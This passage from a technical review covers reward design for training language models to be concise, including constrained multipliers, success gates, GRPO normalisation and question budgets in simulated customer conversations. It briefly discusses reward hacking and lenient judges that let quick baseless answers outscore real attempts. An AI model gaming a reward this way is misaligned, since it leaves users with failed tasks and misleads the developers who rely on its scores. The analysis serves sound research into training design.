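*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design two months earlier, also for mathematical reasoning. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. The method subtracts a penalty only for length beyond the target, and a multiplier adjusts the penalty's strength after each batch.

Leash then clips the reward to between −1 and 1. A wrong answer already receives −1, so extra length can't lower its reward. The clip therefore acts as a success gate, in effect penalizing length only in correct answers. It also ensures that a long correct answer never receives a lower reward than a wrong one, though the two can tie. With a target of 4,000 tokens and a maximum of about 31,000, the longest correct answers fall to −1 once λ reaches about 0.3, and the model then has no incentive to prefer them to wrong answers.

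Li and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with a constant one in otherwise identical runs. The table gives averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model and target length | Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | none | 33.1 | 15,727 |
| 4,000 tokens | constant | 31.5 | 6,635 |
| 4,000 tokens | adaptive | 33.9 | 5,873 |
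| 4 billion parameters, before training | none | 75.5 | 19,553 |
| 12,000 tokens | constant | 73.5 | 15,953 |
| 12,000 tokens | adaptive | 74.6 | 14,428 |
| 8,000 tokens | constant | 69.9 | 12,072 |
| 8,000 tokens | adaptive | 70.1 | 12,042 |

At the first two targets, the adaptive version was both shorter and more accurate. At 8,000 tokens the results were practically the same, even though Li and colleagues used a step size for the multiplier ten times larger than in the other runs. They tried only one constant for each target, which was the adaptive multiplier's starting value. The comparison therefore supports adjusting a rough first guess, but a better constant might have done as well as the adaptive multiplier.

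None of the trained models kept to its target on these test problems. LACONIC's model averaged 2,462 tokens against a budget of 2,000, and 3,976 on the hardest set. An average budget applies across the training tasks, and harder tasks need longer answers. The support assistant could likewise exceed its average of two questions if real customers wrote vaguer requests than the simulated ones. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model may meet a constraint in training and violate it in use, and reply that penalties have the same weakness. With a stated budget, the developer can at least measure the overrun.

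The larger model also lost 5.5 points of accuracy at the 8,000-token target. A budget puts no lower limit on success, so if the developer sets the budget too low, training will push the model to meet it by giving up correct answers.

### A floor under success

The alternative is to fix the level of success and minimize effort. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, did this in an algorithm called PALU. If F is the success floor, the Lagrangian to minimize becomes:

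effort + λ (F − success)

Now λ multiplies success. It rises when success is below the floor, which shifts training toward getting answers right, and falls when success is above the floor, which shifts training toward saving effort. For any positive λ, minimizing this expression is the same as maximizing success − effort/λ, so this objective also contains an exchange rate between success and effort that training adjusts.

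Gao and colleagues considered the gradual adjustment of λ impractical for language models, because it depends on carefully tuned step sizes and many updates. PALU replaces it with a simple rule. Each problem has its own cap on answer length, initially 16,000 tokens, and the system cuts off any answer that reaches it. On each later pass through the data, training looks at the previous eight attempts at the problem:

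- If at least 80% were correct, which with eight attempts means seven or eight, training lowers the cap by the gap between the longest correct answer and the median correct answer.
- Otherwise, training resets the cap to 16,000 tokens.

Suppose the cap is 6,000 tokens, seven of eight attempts succeed, and the correct answers have a maximum length of 6,000 and a median of 3,500. The cap then drops to 3,500, which about half of those correct answers would exceed, so the model has to find shorter solutions. If only five of the next eight attempts succeed, the problem gets its full allowance back. The reward contains no length penalty, but the model learns to be brief because unfinished answers are usually wrong.

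This rule lowers the token cap only on problems where the model can apparently succeed with fewer tokens. If the model solves a problem half the time, it falls short of the 80% floor, so the cap for that problem stays at 16,000 tokens. The floor therefore does not guarantee 80% success overall, which would require a model capable of it. The finished model solved 40% of the problems in the hardest test set.

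Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PALU cut its average response on five sets of mathematics and science problems from 10,280 tokens to 3,537 and raised its average accuracy from 48.6% to 56.2%. Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from reinforcement learning itself, since several other length-reduction methods with the same base model and training data also improved accuracy. One of them reached 55.7%, but it used 4,893 tokens, considerably more than with PALU. On one of the five sets, accuracy with PALU fell from 26.0% to 24.2%.

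The best evidence for a floor comes from a second experiment, in which Gao and colleagues mixed mathematics, logic and science questions. Two comparison methods with a fixed target of 8,000 tokens shortened the smallest model's mathematics and logic answers, but had little effect on its science answers, which already averaged about 6,500 tokens. PALU shortened answers in all three subjects because its rule depends on how often the model succeeds. A developer may know what success rate is acceptable without knowing how long a good answer should be.

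PALU needs correct answers to vary in length. If they were all equally long, removing a single token could turn every success into a failure. Gao and colleagues found that the longest correct answers were typically two to three times as long as the shortest. It is unclear whether conversations have similar slack, because a task may require a small, fixed number of questions. If an assistant needs two questions to get a required date and destination from the user, it cannot gradually reduce that number to 1.7 on that task.

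### Limits on a person's workload

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues limit human work rather than the model tokens discussed so far. Their system, FALCON, classifies a series of images and decides for each one whether to answer itself or defer to a human expert. Deferring too often tires the expert. The researchers mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical 50.

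The simulated expert's accuracy depends on how many images the expert has already handled. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, climbs to 100% as the expert warms up and then declines towards 70%. The state consists of the current image and the expert's workload. Every deferral adds one to the workload, and the reward is 1 for a correct classification, whoever made it.

The constraint sets both an upper and a lower limit on deferral. To have the AI handle about 40% of the images, for example, training must keep the share it defers between 55% and 65%. FALCON uses PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with multipliers, and has one multiplier for each limit. One rises when the system defers too much, making deferral less attractive, and the other rises when it defers too little, encouraging deferral. A developer could similarly set a minimum on how often an assistant consults the user, to stop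 it from guessing when it should ask.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues report that FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods at the same level of human involvement, and that it adapted to simulated experts whose fatigue patterns were not in its training. Its most relevant feature for assistants is that the burden of a request depends on earlier requests, which a fixed penalty per question does not capture. FALCON includes the expert's workload in the state, so the policy can learn that deferring now makes the expert less reliable later. A system with a fixed penalty could do the same, since this part of the design does not depend on the constraint. The experts were simulated, and the experiments involved no conversation.

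### Question budgets in conversation

LACONIC, Leash and PALU were trained without a user, and FALCON's expert only labels images. Two studies from 2026 limited an assistant's questions in simulated conversations, but they imposed the limit after training.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight language models on customer service and online shopping. The simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. An *interruption budget* capped the number of optional questions in each conversation, but exchanges that company policy required, such as identity checks, did not count. The prompt stated the budget. Once the model had used it up, the system refused further questions and the model had to continue without them. Unlike the budgets in LACONIC and Leash, this is a hard limit on every conversation, so the model cannot make up for asking one user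 too many questions by asking other users fewer.

The researchers measured effort with a *user-attention cost*. Each question adds 1 to 3 units: one for the interruption, up to one more if the question is hard to read, and up to one more if it is avoidable, for example because the user has already given the answer. A language model judged the last two. The measure agrees reasonably well with human opinion. When two conversations contained the same number of questions and annotators had a preference, they found the one with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time. Only two annotators made these comparisons, and they worked from transcripts.

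Without a budget, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per conversation and earned a task reward of 49.4 out of 100. The table shows the effect of each budget.

| Budget | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost (points) | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
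| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

Budgets look worse in the last column, which counts only the benefit of asking, because the models earned much of their reward without asking anything. A budget of one question gave up half of that benefit. But the questions that a three-question budget removed had earned only 1.8 points per unit of attention used, compared with an average of 3.5 for all questions.

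Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%, so a firm limit controlled their behaviour much better than an instruction. But to decide whether the limit was worthwhile, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues had to return to weighing reward against attention. They calculate that a budget is better for users who would give up more than about two points of reward to avoid one unit of demand on their attention, and worse for other users. A defender of fixed penalties can fairly say that a budget only moves this trade-off from the training objective to the choice of limit.

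The best budget also varied with the model. At an exchange rate of three points per unit, the three models that gained most from asking questions did best with a budget of two or three questions, and the other five did best with one. On a separate set of research tasks, where users held 2 to 20 hidden clues, budgets of one to eight questions reduced the demand on users' attention by only 15.6% and did not leave users better off at that exchange rate.

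A budget on the number of questions does not determine which ones the assistant asks. In the shopping tasks, even models with no budget obtained only 31% of the requirements that users were holding back, so failing to ask needed questions was a bigger problem than asking too many. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues also had the assistant check each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said. This reduced the demand on users' attention by another 13% with little loss of reward, and removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, the same kind of check made the results worse for the same demand on attention. A model trained with a limit on the number of questions might also learn to pack several into one message, which would satisfy the budget without saving the user much work.

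Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, found that extra questions can stop helping with the task. They trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a larger assistant. The reward for a question was the increase in the probability the small model assigned to the user's true goal after the answer. Not asking earned zero, so a question that only added confusion scored worse than not asking. When the trained model could choose whether to ask, it asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. The assistant's success rate was 17.8%, compared with 15.4% when no questions were asked.

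The researchers then varied the maximum number of questions from zero upwards. Average success rose from about 15% to over 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell, most clearly in airline tasks. The test set had 50 airline tasks, so a small decline there could be due to chance. Success was still improving between limits of 6 and 16, but beyond 16 additional questions made conversations longer without any benefit. Deng and colleagues suggest that unnecessary exchanges distract the assistant from the information it needs.

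When more questions reduce success, training on success alone should already discourage them. A limit on effort matters when another question would still help a little but the user would rather not answer it. These two studies show that a limit can work in such cases when a system outside the assistant enforces it. Neither study trained the assistant with a multiplier on user effort, so they don't show whether a model trained under a budget would learn to choose better questions than one whose extra questions are blocked.

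### Oscillation and noise

The main technical objection is that the policy and the multiplier, λ, may oscillate without settling. In the three-batch example, after the third batch, the assistant asks fewer questions than the budget allows, yet λ is 0.13, higher than it was after the first batch, when users faced four questions. Because λ accumulates past violations, training continues to discourage questions until enough batches under budget have brought it down. By then the assistant may ask almost nothing. λ then falls towards zero, the questions return, and the cycle starts again.

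The standard remedy is *damping*. Ramirez and colleagues recommend proportional-integral (PI) control, which adds a term for the current violation to the accumulated one. With a weight of 0.1 on the current violation and the same three averages, the effective multiplier would be 0.20, 0.20 and 0.11 instead of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.13. This multiplier is higher while the assistant is far over budget and eases sooner once the assistant is under. On a problem where the plain updates do not converge, Ramirez and colleagues found the correct solution with PI control, provided the damping was strong enough.

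Noise is harder to remove. Training estimates average effort from a batch of conversations, and the estimate varies from batch to batch even if the policy doesn't change. Suppose the number of questions has a standard deviation of 2 and the batch contains 64 independent conversations. The average then has a standard error of 0.25, or 12.5% of a budget of two questions. With a step size of 0.1, chance alone moves λ by about 0.0125 per batch, roughly a tenth of its value in the example. A smaller step would reduce this noise but would also slow λ's response to a real violation.

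Both remedies add settings that someone has to choose, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that constrained methods do not yet work reliably without such tuning. They argue that a poor step size makes training solve the right problem badly, whereas a poor penalty coefficient makes it solve a different problem. The language-model studies support both the objection and this defence. LACONIC and Leash kept λ stable with one-sided penalties and upper limits, without PI control, while Gao and colleagues abandoned a continuously changing multiplier.

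Conversations add a problem that damping cannot fix, because both effort and success are measured with a simulated user. Phan and colleagues found that an assistant can succeed far more often with simulated users than with people. An assistant trained to a success floor of 80% could easily meet it in simulation, causing λ to fall and the assistant to start saving effort, even though its success rate with real users was still well below 80%. The developer would have to measure success with people before relying on the floor.

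## The case for penalizing effort only when the task succeeds

A fixed penalty lowers the reward for every attempt that uses effort, including failed ones. LACONIC's multiplier does the same for answers over the budget, although its ceiling keeps wrong answers scoring below correct ones. An assistant that is going to fail therefore scores best by failing quickly. Suppose a user wants help with a bug that the assistant can rarely fix. Asking eight questions and then failing scores lower than apologizing at once, so training makes the apology more likely. A success gate removes this incentive by applying the effort penalty only to attempts that succeed.

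### When giving up pays

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant succeeds if it spends effort *c*, and suppose that it certainly fails if it gives up at once. Giving up then earns 0 under both objectives. The expected reward for trying is:

- **Weighted sum:** p(1 − w c) + (1 − p)(−w c) = p − w c
- **Success gate:** p(1 − w c) + (1 − p) × 0 = p(1 − w c)

The weighted sum therefore favours trying only if *p* is greater than w c. The gate favours trying at any nonzero *p*, as long as w c is below 1.

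If *w* is 0.05 and the assistant asks eight questions, the penalty *wc* is 0.4. With a 20% chance of success, the expected reward for trying is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 under the weighted sum and 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12 under the gate.

A defender of the weighted sum can reply that giving up is the right decision here. For the user in the earlier example, a finished task was worth ten minutes and each question took half a minute to answer. Answering eight questions would take four minutes of her time for an expected benefit worth two minutes.

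The better argument for the gate is that penalizing failed attempts can keep the model from improving. A model that fixes this kind of bug 20% of the time today might fix it 60% of the time after more training, and eight questions would then be worth her time. But it learns only from the attempts it makes. If the penalty teaches it to give up while *p* is still 20%, it stops making those attempts. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report on training a reasoning model, describes a milder form of this problem. A length penalty could slow the early phase of training, so the team first trained without one and added it later.

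The gate still discourages effort that adds little. Suppose the assistant could answer now and succeed with probability p₀, or ask *c* questions first and succeed with probability p₁. Asking scores higher on average under the weighted sum if p₁ − p₀ > w c, and under the gate if p₁ − p₀ > w c p₁, so the gate in effect multiplies the penalty for each question by the chance of success. If *w* is 0.05, a question that raises the chance of success to 90% must add more than 4.5 percentage points to be worth asking, while one that raises it to 20% must add more than 1 point. An assistant trained with a gate will therefore be most persistent on the tasks where it is least likely to succeed.

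A designer can also choose something in between, a *partial gate* with a separate coefficient *v* for effort in failed attempts:

reward = s(1 − w c) − (1 − s) v c

Setting *v* to 0 gives the full gate, and setting it equal to *w* gives the weighted sum.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

GRPO's normalization gives the choice of *v* a larger effect than is apparent from the formula. As shown earlier, *w* cancels when every attempt in a group succeeds. Suppose four correct solutions have lengths of 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 2,000 tokens. The mean is 1,400 and the standard deviation is about 374, so the advantages are +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60 for any positive *w*.

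If all four attempts fail instead, *v* cancels in the same way, so any positive *v*, however small, produces those same four advantages and trains the model to fail in fewer tokens. With a full gate, all four rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The table compares the two objectives, with a *w* of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens in the mixed group.

| Group | Objective | 1,000 tokens | 1,200 tokens | 1,400 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
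|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed | either | +1.07 | +0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |
| All fail | weighted sum | +1.07 | +0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |
| All fail | full gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest and longest succeed | weighted sum | +1.10 | −0.98 | −1.02 | +0.90 |
| Shortest and longest succeed | full gate | +1.11 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +0.88 |

The two objectives are almost the same in the mixed group, so under GRPO the gate matters mainly when every attempt in a group fails. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, this happens in 41% of groups of four but only 2.8% of groups of sixteen.

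A gate changes nothing in groups where every attempt succeeds. The correct 2,000-token solution in the first row has an advantage of −1.60, so training discourages it more strongly than the wrong answers in the mixed group. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, showed that some correct answers in an all-correct group must have negative advantages, however small the coefficient. They discard these groups during training.

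Arora and Zanette kept the groups but dropped the division by the standard deviation. They subtracted the mean reward of the other attempts from each reward. In the all-success group, with the same *w* of 0.1, the advantages become +0.053, +0.027, 0 and −0.080, and halving *w* halves them. When they tested restoring the division, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy fell sharply. Another method, DRPO, gives shorter correct answers more weight. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that DRPO still keeps the signal positive for every correct answer.

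### Measuring length against other successes

The reward that Arora and Zanette used is a full gate:

r = s × [1 − w σ((L − m)/d)]

Here *L* is the answer's length, and *m* and *d* are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same problem. The sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 for a correct answer of average length, about 0.73 for one that is a standard deviation longer, and about 0.27 for one that is a standard deviation shorter. When *w* is 0.2, these answers earn rewards of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95.

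Comparing the lengths of answers to the same problem avoids penalizing the model for the longer solutions that hard problems need. Arora and Zanette trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With a *w* of 0.1, its answers on a standard set of problems shortened from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy dropped by one percentage point. With a *w* of 0.2, it used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school problems and 22% fewer on competition problems than a model trained in the same way without a penalty.

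They also proved that the best policy under this reward is always correct. The proof assumes that every problem has a correct answer and that the model can learn to produce it every time. But a weighted sum has the same property if *c* stays between 0 and 1 and *w* is below 1, because every correct answer then earns more than zero and no wrong answer does. The two objectives differ when success is uncertain, which the proof's assumptions rule out.

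Li, Lou and colleagues object to the division by *d*. Correct answers to an easy problem tend to have similar lengths, so *d* is small and a few extra tokens can lower the reward as much as thousands do on a hard problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this reward for 800 steps. On the easier of two test sets, ordinary GRPO scored 87.2%, while the gated reward scored 76.0% with a *w* of 0.01 and 60.5% with a *w* of 0.2. On competition problems, accuracy held at about 41%, but answers still averaged around 10,000 tokens. The gated model wrote one garbled line of working when asked to rotate a complex number by 90 degrees, and never gave a correct answer.

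However, they report using GRPO's standard advantage throughout, which includes the division that Arora and Zanette had warned against. Answers to the easier problems averaged 1,349 tokens when *w* was 0.01 and 1,265 when it was 0.2, as we would expect if the division had largely cancelled the effect of *w*. The poor results may therefore come as much from GRPO as from the reward.

Other methods also adjust the pressure for brevity according to how often the model solves a problem. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a length reward that applies only to correct answers, and only on problems where average accuracy reaches a threshold. It therefore doesn't discourage length in wrong answers or in correct answers to hard problems. TWYN, a baseline in *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), compares answers in pairs, so that shorter correct answers score higher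 and all wrong answers score equally low.

### Penalizing only the longest failures

The length reward in Kimi k1.5 is a partial gate. For each attempt *i* at a problem, the Kimi Team calculates:

xᵢ = 0.5 − (Lᵢ − shortest length)/(longest length − shortest length)

The shortest and longest lengths come from all attempts at the problem, right or wrong. A correct answer receives w xᵢ on top of its success reward, and a wrong answer receives w xᵢ only if xᵢ is negative. For lengths of 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 2,000 tokens, xᵢ is 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.5. A wrong answer therefore earns no bonus for being short, but loses reward if it is longer than the midpoint between the shortest and longest lengths.

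This weakens the incentive to fail quickly without removing it. If all four attempts fail, their length rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.5w. Subtracting the mean, as the Kimi Team does, gives each of the three shorter failures +0.125w and the longest −0.375w, so training favours the three shorter failures equally. The midpoint depends on the group, so it falls as failures get shorter, and a 1,400-token failure that is not penalized now may be penalized later.

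*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that this design could encourage reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. When Li, Lou and colleagues tried the Kimi reward, training collapsed, which they attributed to adding the length term without a gate. But the Kimi Team subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If it did divide, the four failures would have advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73 for any *w*. The Kimi Team's model scored 77.5% on a 2024 mathematics competition, so a penalty on long failures does not have to ruin training.

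A fixed length limit avoids the moving midpoint. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) applies its length term only to correct answers, but scores any answer over the limit −1, compared with 0 for a wrong answer within it. Shortening a wrong answer that is already within the limit therefore earns no extra reward.

### Reward collapse and adaptive gates

The most direct comparison of gated and ungated penalties is *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, by Jungseob Lee and colleagues (June 2026). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using 16 attempts per problem and up to 1,200 steps, and changed only the reward between runs. They were looking for *reward collapse*, a lasting fall in both answer length and accuracy.

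Two of their rewards differ mainly in the gate. One is the weighted sum s − 0.3L/M, where M is the maximum length of 8,192 tokens. The other, s + 0.3s(1 − L/M), gives correct answers a bonus for brevity and ignores the length of wrong answers. An extra token in a correct answer lowers both rewards by the same amount. The table shows results on 500 test problems at the end of training, except for the success-only result, which is from step 1,000.

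| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8 | 5,553 |
| Success only | 88.8 | 4,091 |
| Weighted sum | 68.0 | 561 |
| Fixed gate, first run | 84.4 | 2,255 |
| Fixed gate, second run | 59.6 | 591 |
| Adaptive gate | 88.4 | 2,134 |

At step 400, the weighted sum still looked successful, with 86.8% accuracy and 3,279 tokens, so a developer who stopped there would not have seen the collapse.

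Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the penalty on wrong answers. In mixed groups, this penalty puts a small but constant pressure on failures to be short. In groups where every answer is wrong, normalization turns it into a strong signal. The advantages stay bounded as the failures approach the same length, although Lee and colleagues argue that they grow without limit. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 whenever the lengths differ, and in a group of sixteen none can exceed about 3.9. The advantage per token of difference does grow without limit, so failures that differ by five tokens can push the model as hard as failures that differ by five hundred, and the pressure doesn't fade as answers shorten.

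Lee and colleagues also added a penalty on wrong answers to the fixed gate, with a *v* of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, and accuracy fell by more than 20 points in all three runs. It is unclear whether this shows that even a tiny *v* is dangerous, because their printed formula subtracts v(1 − L/M) from wrong answers, which penalizes short failures more than long ones and should make failures longer. Either the formula contains a sign error or their explanation does not fit these runs. The weighted-sum run does not have this problem.

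The fixed gate also collapsed in one of its two runs. Lee and colleagues attribute this to excessive pressure on correct answers, which is consistent with the all-success groups described above. The other run did badly on harder problems, with accuracy on an olympiad test set falling from 55.3% to 33.2%.

Their solution, ACOER, keeps the gate and adjusts the bonus during training:

r = s × [1 + w g(L/B)], where g(x) = log(1 + 5(1 − x))/log 6

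The function *g* falls from 1 for an empty answer to 0 for an answer of length *B*. Unlike the budget in a constrained objective, *B* changes with the model's recent answers. It is 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The coefficient *w* starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at each adjustment, unless accuracy has fallen by two percentage points or more over the last 100 steps, in which case *w* shrinks by 5%. As printed, *g* is undefined for answers of 1.2*B* or longer, so an implementation needs a separate rule for them.

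The model trained with ACOER used 62% fewer tokens than the original on the 500 test problems and kept its accuracy on the olympiad set. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. But these results come from a single training run, and since training with the fixed gate was stable in one run out of two, one stable run could be luck. The mechanism is also incomplete, because lowering *w* reduces the pressure to use fewer tokens only in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. When every answer in a group is correct, normalization cancels ACOER's *w* as it cancels any other.

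### Success that comes in degrees

Using a gate requires deciding whether an attempt succeeded, but many conversations succeed only partly. A document can be fairly close to what the user wanted, and a function can pass seven of its ten tests. A threshold on the success score determines which attempts count as successes, but it can reverse the ranking of two attempts. Suppose the penalty applies only when the score is at least 0.7, and two equally long replies would each lose 0.1. A reply that scores 0.71 ends up with 0.61, while one that scores 0.69 stays at 0.69.

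Li, Lou and colleagues trained a chat model with several thresholds, all of which led to lower task rewards than GRPO without a length penalty and to shorter replies than the original model's. A threshold does less harm if only attempts above it can earn a bonus for brevity, because crossing it then never lowers the reward. The conditioned reward in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works this way.

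Li, Lou and colleagues prefer to multiply:

r = s/(1 + w L/L̄)

Here L̄ is the group's average length. When *s* is 0 or 1, this product is a full gate. When *s* is 0.5, the reduction for length is half as large as for a complete success. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on single-turn chat requests. Its score on a test of difficult prompts rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while the average length of its replies barely changed, from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Ordinary GRPO reached 90.6 with replies twice as long.

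The product can still favour the worse of two similar replies. With a *w* of 0.33, a reply of quality 0.80 and 1,000 tokens earns 0.585, while one of quality 0.78 and 800 tokens earns 0.603. If these two formed a group, training would discourage the better one. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often this happens by applying the product to stored groups of replies. The product reversed the sign of 11.73% of the advantages with graded quality scores, compared with 0.30% when they converted the same scores to pass or fail.

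Their alternative computes the advantages from quality alone. It then adds a limited bonus to replies that have a positive advantage and are shorter than average for that group, so length can never change an advantage's sign. On instruction following, difficult prompts and creative writing, this method cut the length of a 4-billion-parameter model's output by about 32% compared with training on quality alone, and kept all the improvement in quality. The product kept 75.5% of the improvement at a similar length.

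A reply has a positive advantage if it is better than its group's average, so when every reply is poor, the best of them can still get a bonus for brevity. Unlike a full gate, this method therefore does not stop a model from learning to fail briefly. All these experiments used single replies, with no user to answer the model's questions.

### Failed conversations and the user's time

A failed attempt at a mathematics problem wastes the provider's tokens, but a failed conversation can also waste the user's time. A full gate gives a failed conversation a reward of zero whether the user answered one question or twenty. In the earlier example, asking eight questions for a 20% chance of success left the user two minutes worse off on average, yet it earned a positive reward under the gate.

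A defender can reply that the assistant doesn't know in advance which conversations will fail, so if it learns to ask short, relevant questions in those that succeed, it should do the same in the rest. Sun and colleagues' clipped reward resembles a gate, because a session with a task score of zero can't receive a negative reward, however demanding its questions are. Their model still learned to avoid demanding questions in simulation. This support is indirect and weak, because they did not compare the model with one trained without clipping.

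The reply also becomes less convincing as a conversation goes on. By the tenth question, a failing conversation may look quite different from a successful one, perhaps because the user keeps answering "I don't know". The full gate then gives the assistant almost no reason to stop.

A partial gate does give the assistant a reason to give up. Trying is better than giving up at once if p(1 − w c) > (1 − p) v c. With a 20% chance of success, eight questions and a *w* of 0.05, this holds when *v* is below about 0.019. The assistant would keep trying with a *v* of 0.01, but would learn to give up with a *v* of 0.03.

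Under GRPO, however, *v* cancels in groups where every conversation fails, so even a *v* of 0.001 would push the assistant to fail quickly. A developer can reduce this pressure by leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Arora and Zanette did, or by giving failed conversations an allowance, for example by penalizing only the questions after the sixth. If four failed conversations contain two, three, five and nine questions, training then discourages only the longest. Once every failed conversation stays within six questions, their rewards are equal and training stops pushing the assistant to fail sooner. LACONIC's clipped cost works the same way for answers within the budget. An allowance would suit conversations better than a full gate, because it limits the time users can lose and still lets the assistant practise on difficult requests. This is untested, because none of the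 experiments with gates so far trained an assistant to converse with a user.

### When the judge of success is wrong

With a gate, the judge's verdict on success also determines whether the effort penalty applies. The effect of a wrong verdict depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 30% of failures. An assistant that gives a quick, baseless answer then earns 0.30 on average. If it asks eight questions and has a 20% chance of real success, the judge accepts the result 44% of the time (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%), and the gated reward is 0.44 × 0.6 = 0.264. The quick answer now earns more, whereas with a perfect judge the attempt did. The gap is wider under the weighted sum, which gives 0.30 for the quick answer and 0.04 for the attempt. But a designer would choose the gate because it guarantees that a real attempt earns more than a baseless answer, and that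 guarantee holds only if failures earn nothing.

The opposite mistake does less harm under a gate. If the judge wrongly rejects half of all successes, regardless of their length, every expected reward under the gate halves, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Under the weighted sum, the value of success halves but the penalty stays the same, so the assistant behaves as if *w* were twice as large.

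In conversations, there is a real danger that failures will be accepted as successes. The helpfulness judge in Wu and colleagues' tokenizing example scored the wrong guess above the useful question, and Phan and colleagues found that most simulated users made success easier than real people did. Mathematics has a similar problem, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The Kimi Team therefore removed multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, along with any problem whose answer a model could guess within eight attempts without reasoning. A developer could run a comparable check on conversations by forbidding the assistant to ask questions and seeing which tasks the judge still marks as successful. If a task depends on details that only the user knows, frequent success without asking suggests that the judge is too lenient.

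## Whether a fixed coefficient can reproduce a constrained solution

Primal-dual training improves the assistant on a weighted sum while adjusting the coefficient. If the coefficient settles, the developer could retrain from scratch with *w* fixed at its final value. This second run sometimes produces the same assistant. If it always did, constraints would be only a convenient way to find *w*. The result depends on whether the limit applies on average or to every conversation, and on whether the assistant may choose between strategies at random.

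### Three strategies and two kinds of limit

Suppose an assistant can handle a request in three ways. The numbers are invented, and the last three columns give the weighted sum s − w c for different values of *w*.

| Strategy | Chance of success | User's time | w = 0.05 | w = 0.10 | w = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: answer at once | 0.50 | 1 minute | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| B: ask a little | 0.65 | 3 minutes | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
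| C: ask a lot | 0.90 | 5 minutes | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

No value of *w* makes B the best strategy. B beats A only if *w* is below 0.075, because it adds 0.15 to the chance of success but takes two minutes longer. It beats C only if *w* is above 0.125, because it saves two minutes but lowers the chance of success by 0.25. C is the best strategy when *w* is below 0.10, and A is the best when *w* is above 0.10. Yet neither A nor C beats B on both success and time.

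Now suppose the developer sets a limit of three minutes. If the limit applies to the average over all conversations, B meets it exactly, but the assistant can do better by using A with half its users and C with the other half. This also averages three minutes, and it raises the success rate from 0.65 to 0.70. If the limit applies to every conversation, the assistant can't use C, and B is the best choice.

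Under the average limit, nobody has a three-minute conversation, and half the users spend five minutes. That is acceptable if the limit is meant to protect the provider's computing capacity, because only total use matters. LACONIC, by Liu and colleagues, sets a token budget of this kind. A limit meant to protect users' patience should probably apply to each conversation, because a user who spends five minutes gains nothing from someone else's short one.

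Some limits lie between these two. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the policy's input, which allows limits on how often, or by how much, individual attempts overrun. For example, if at most 10% of conversations may exceed three minutes, the assistant can use C for 10% of them and B for the rest, and succeed 67.5% of the time. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a stricter design by Sootla and colleagues, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the accumulated cost passes the limit. An assistant with a limit on questions needs no extra input to track its cost, since the transcript shows how many it has asked.

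### A different penalty can select B

A fixed coefficient can also enforce a limit on every conversation if it multiplies only the effort above the limit. With the reward s − w max(c − 3, 0), A and B incur no penalty and C is penalized for two minutes, so B is the best strategy for any *w* above 0.125. This penalty requires the developer to specify the limit as well as the coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties on violations from their criticism of fixed coefficients.

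LACONIC's clipped cost has this form, although its budget is an average. With a budget of three minutes, λ would rise while the assistant used C. When λ reached 0.375, the penalty on C's relative overrun of two-thirds would equal C's advantage of 0.25 over B. Above that value, the assistant would switch to B, which averages exactly three minutes, and λ would stop changing. Training would therefore end with a success rate of 0.65, although 0.70 is achievable with the same average time.

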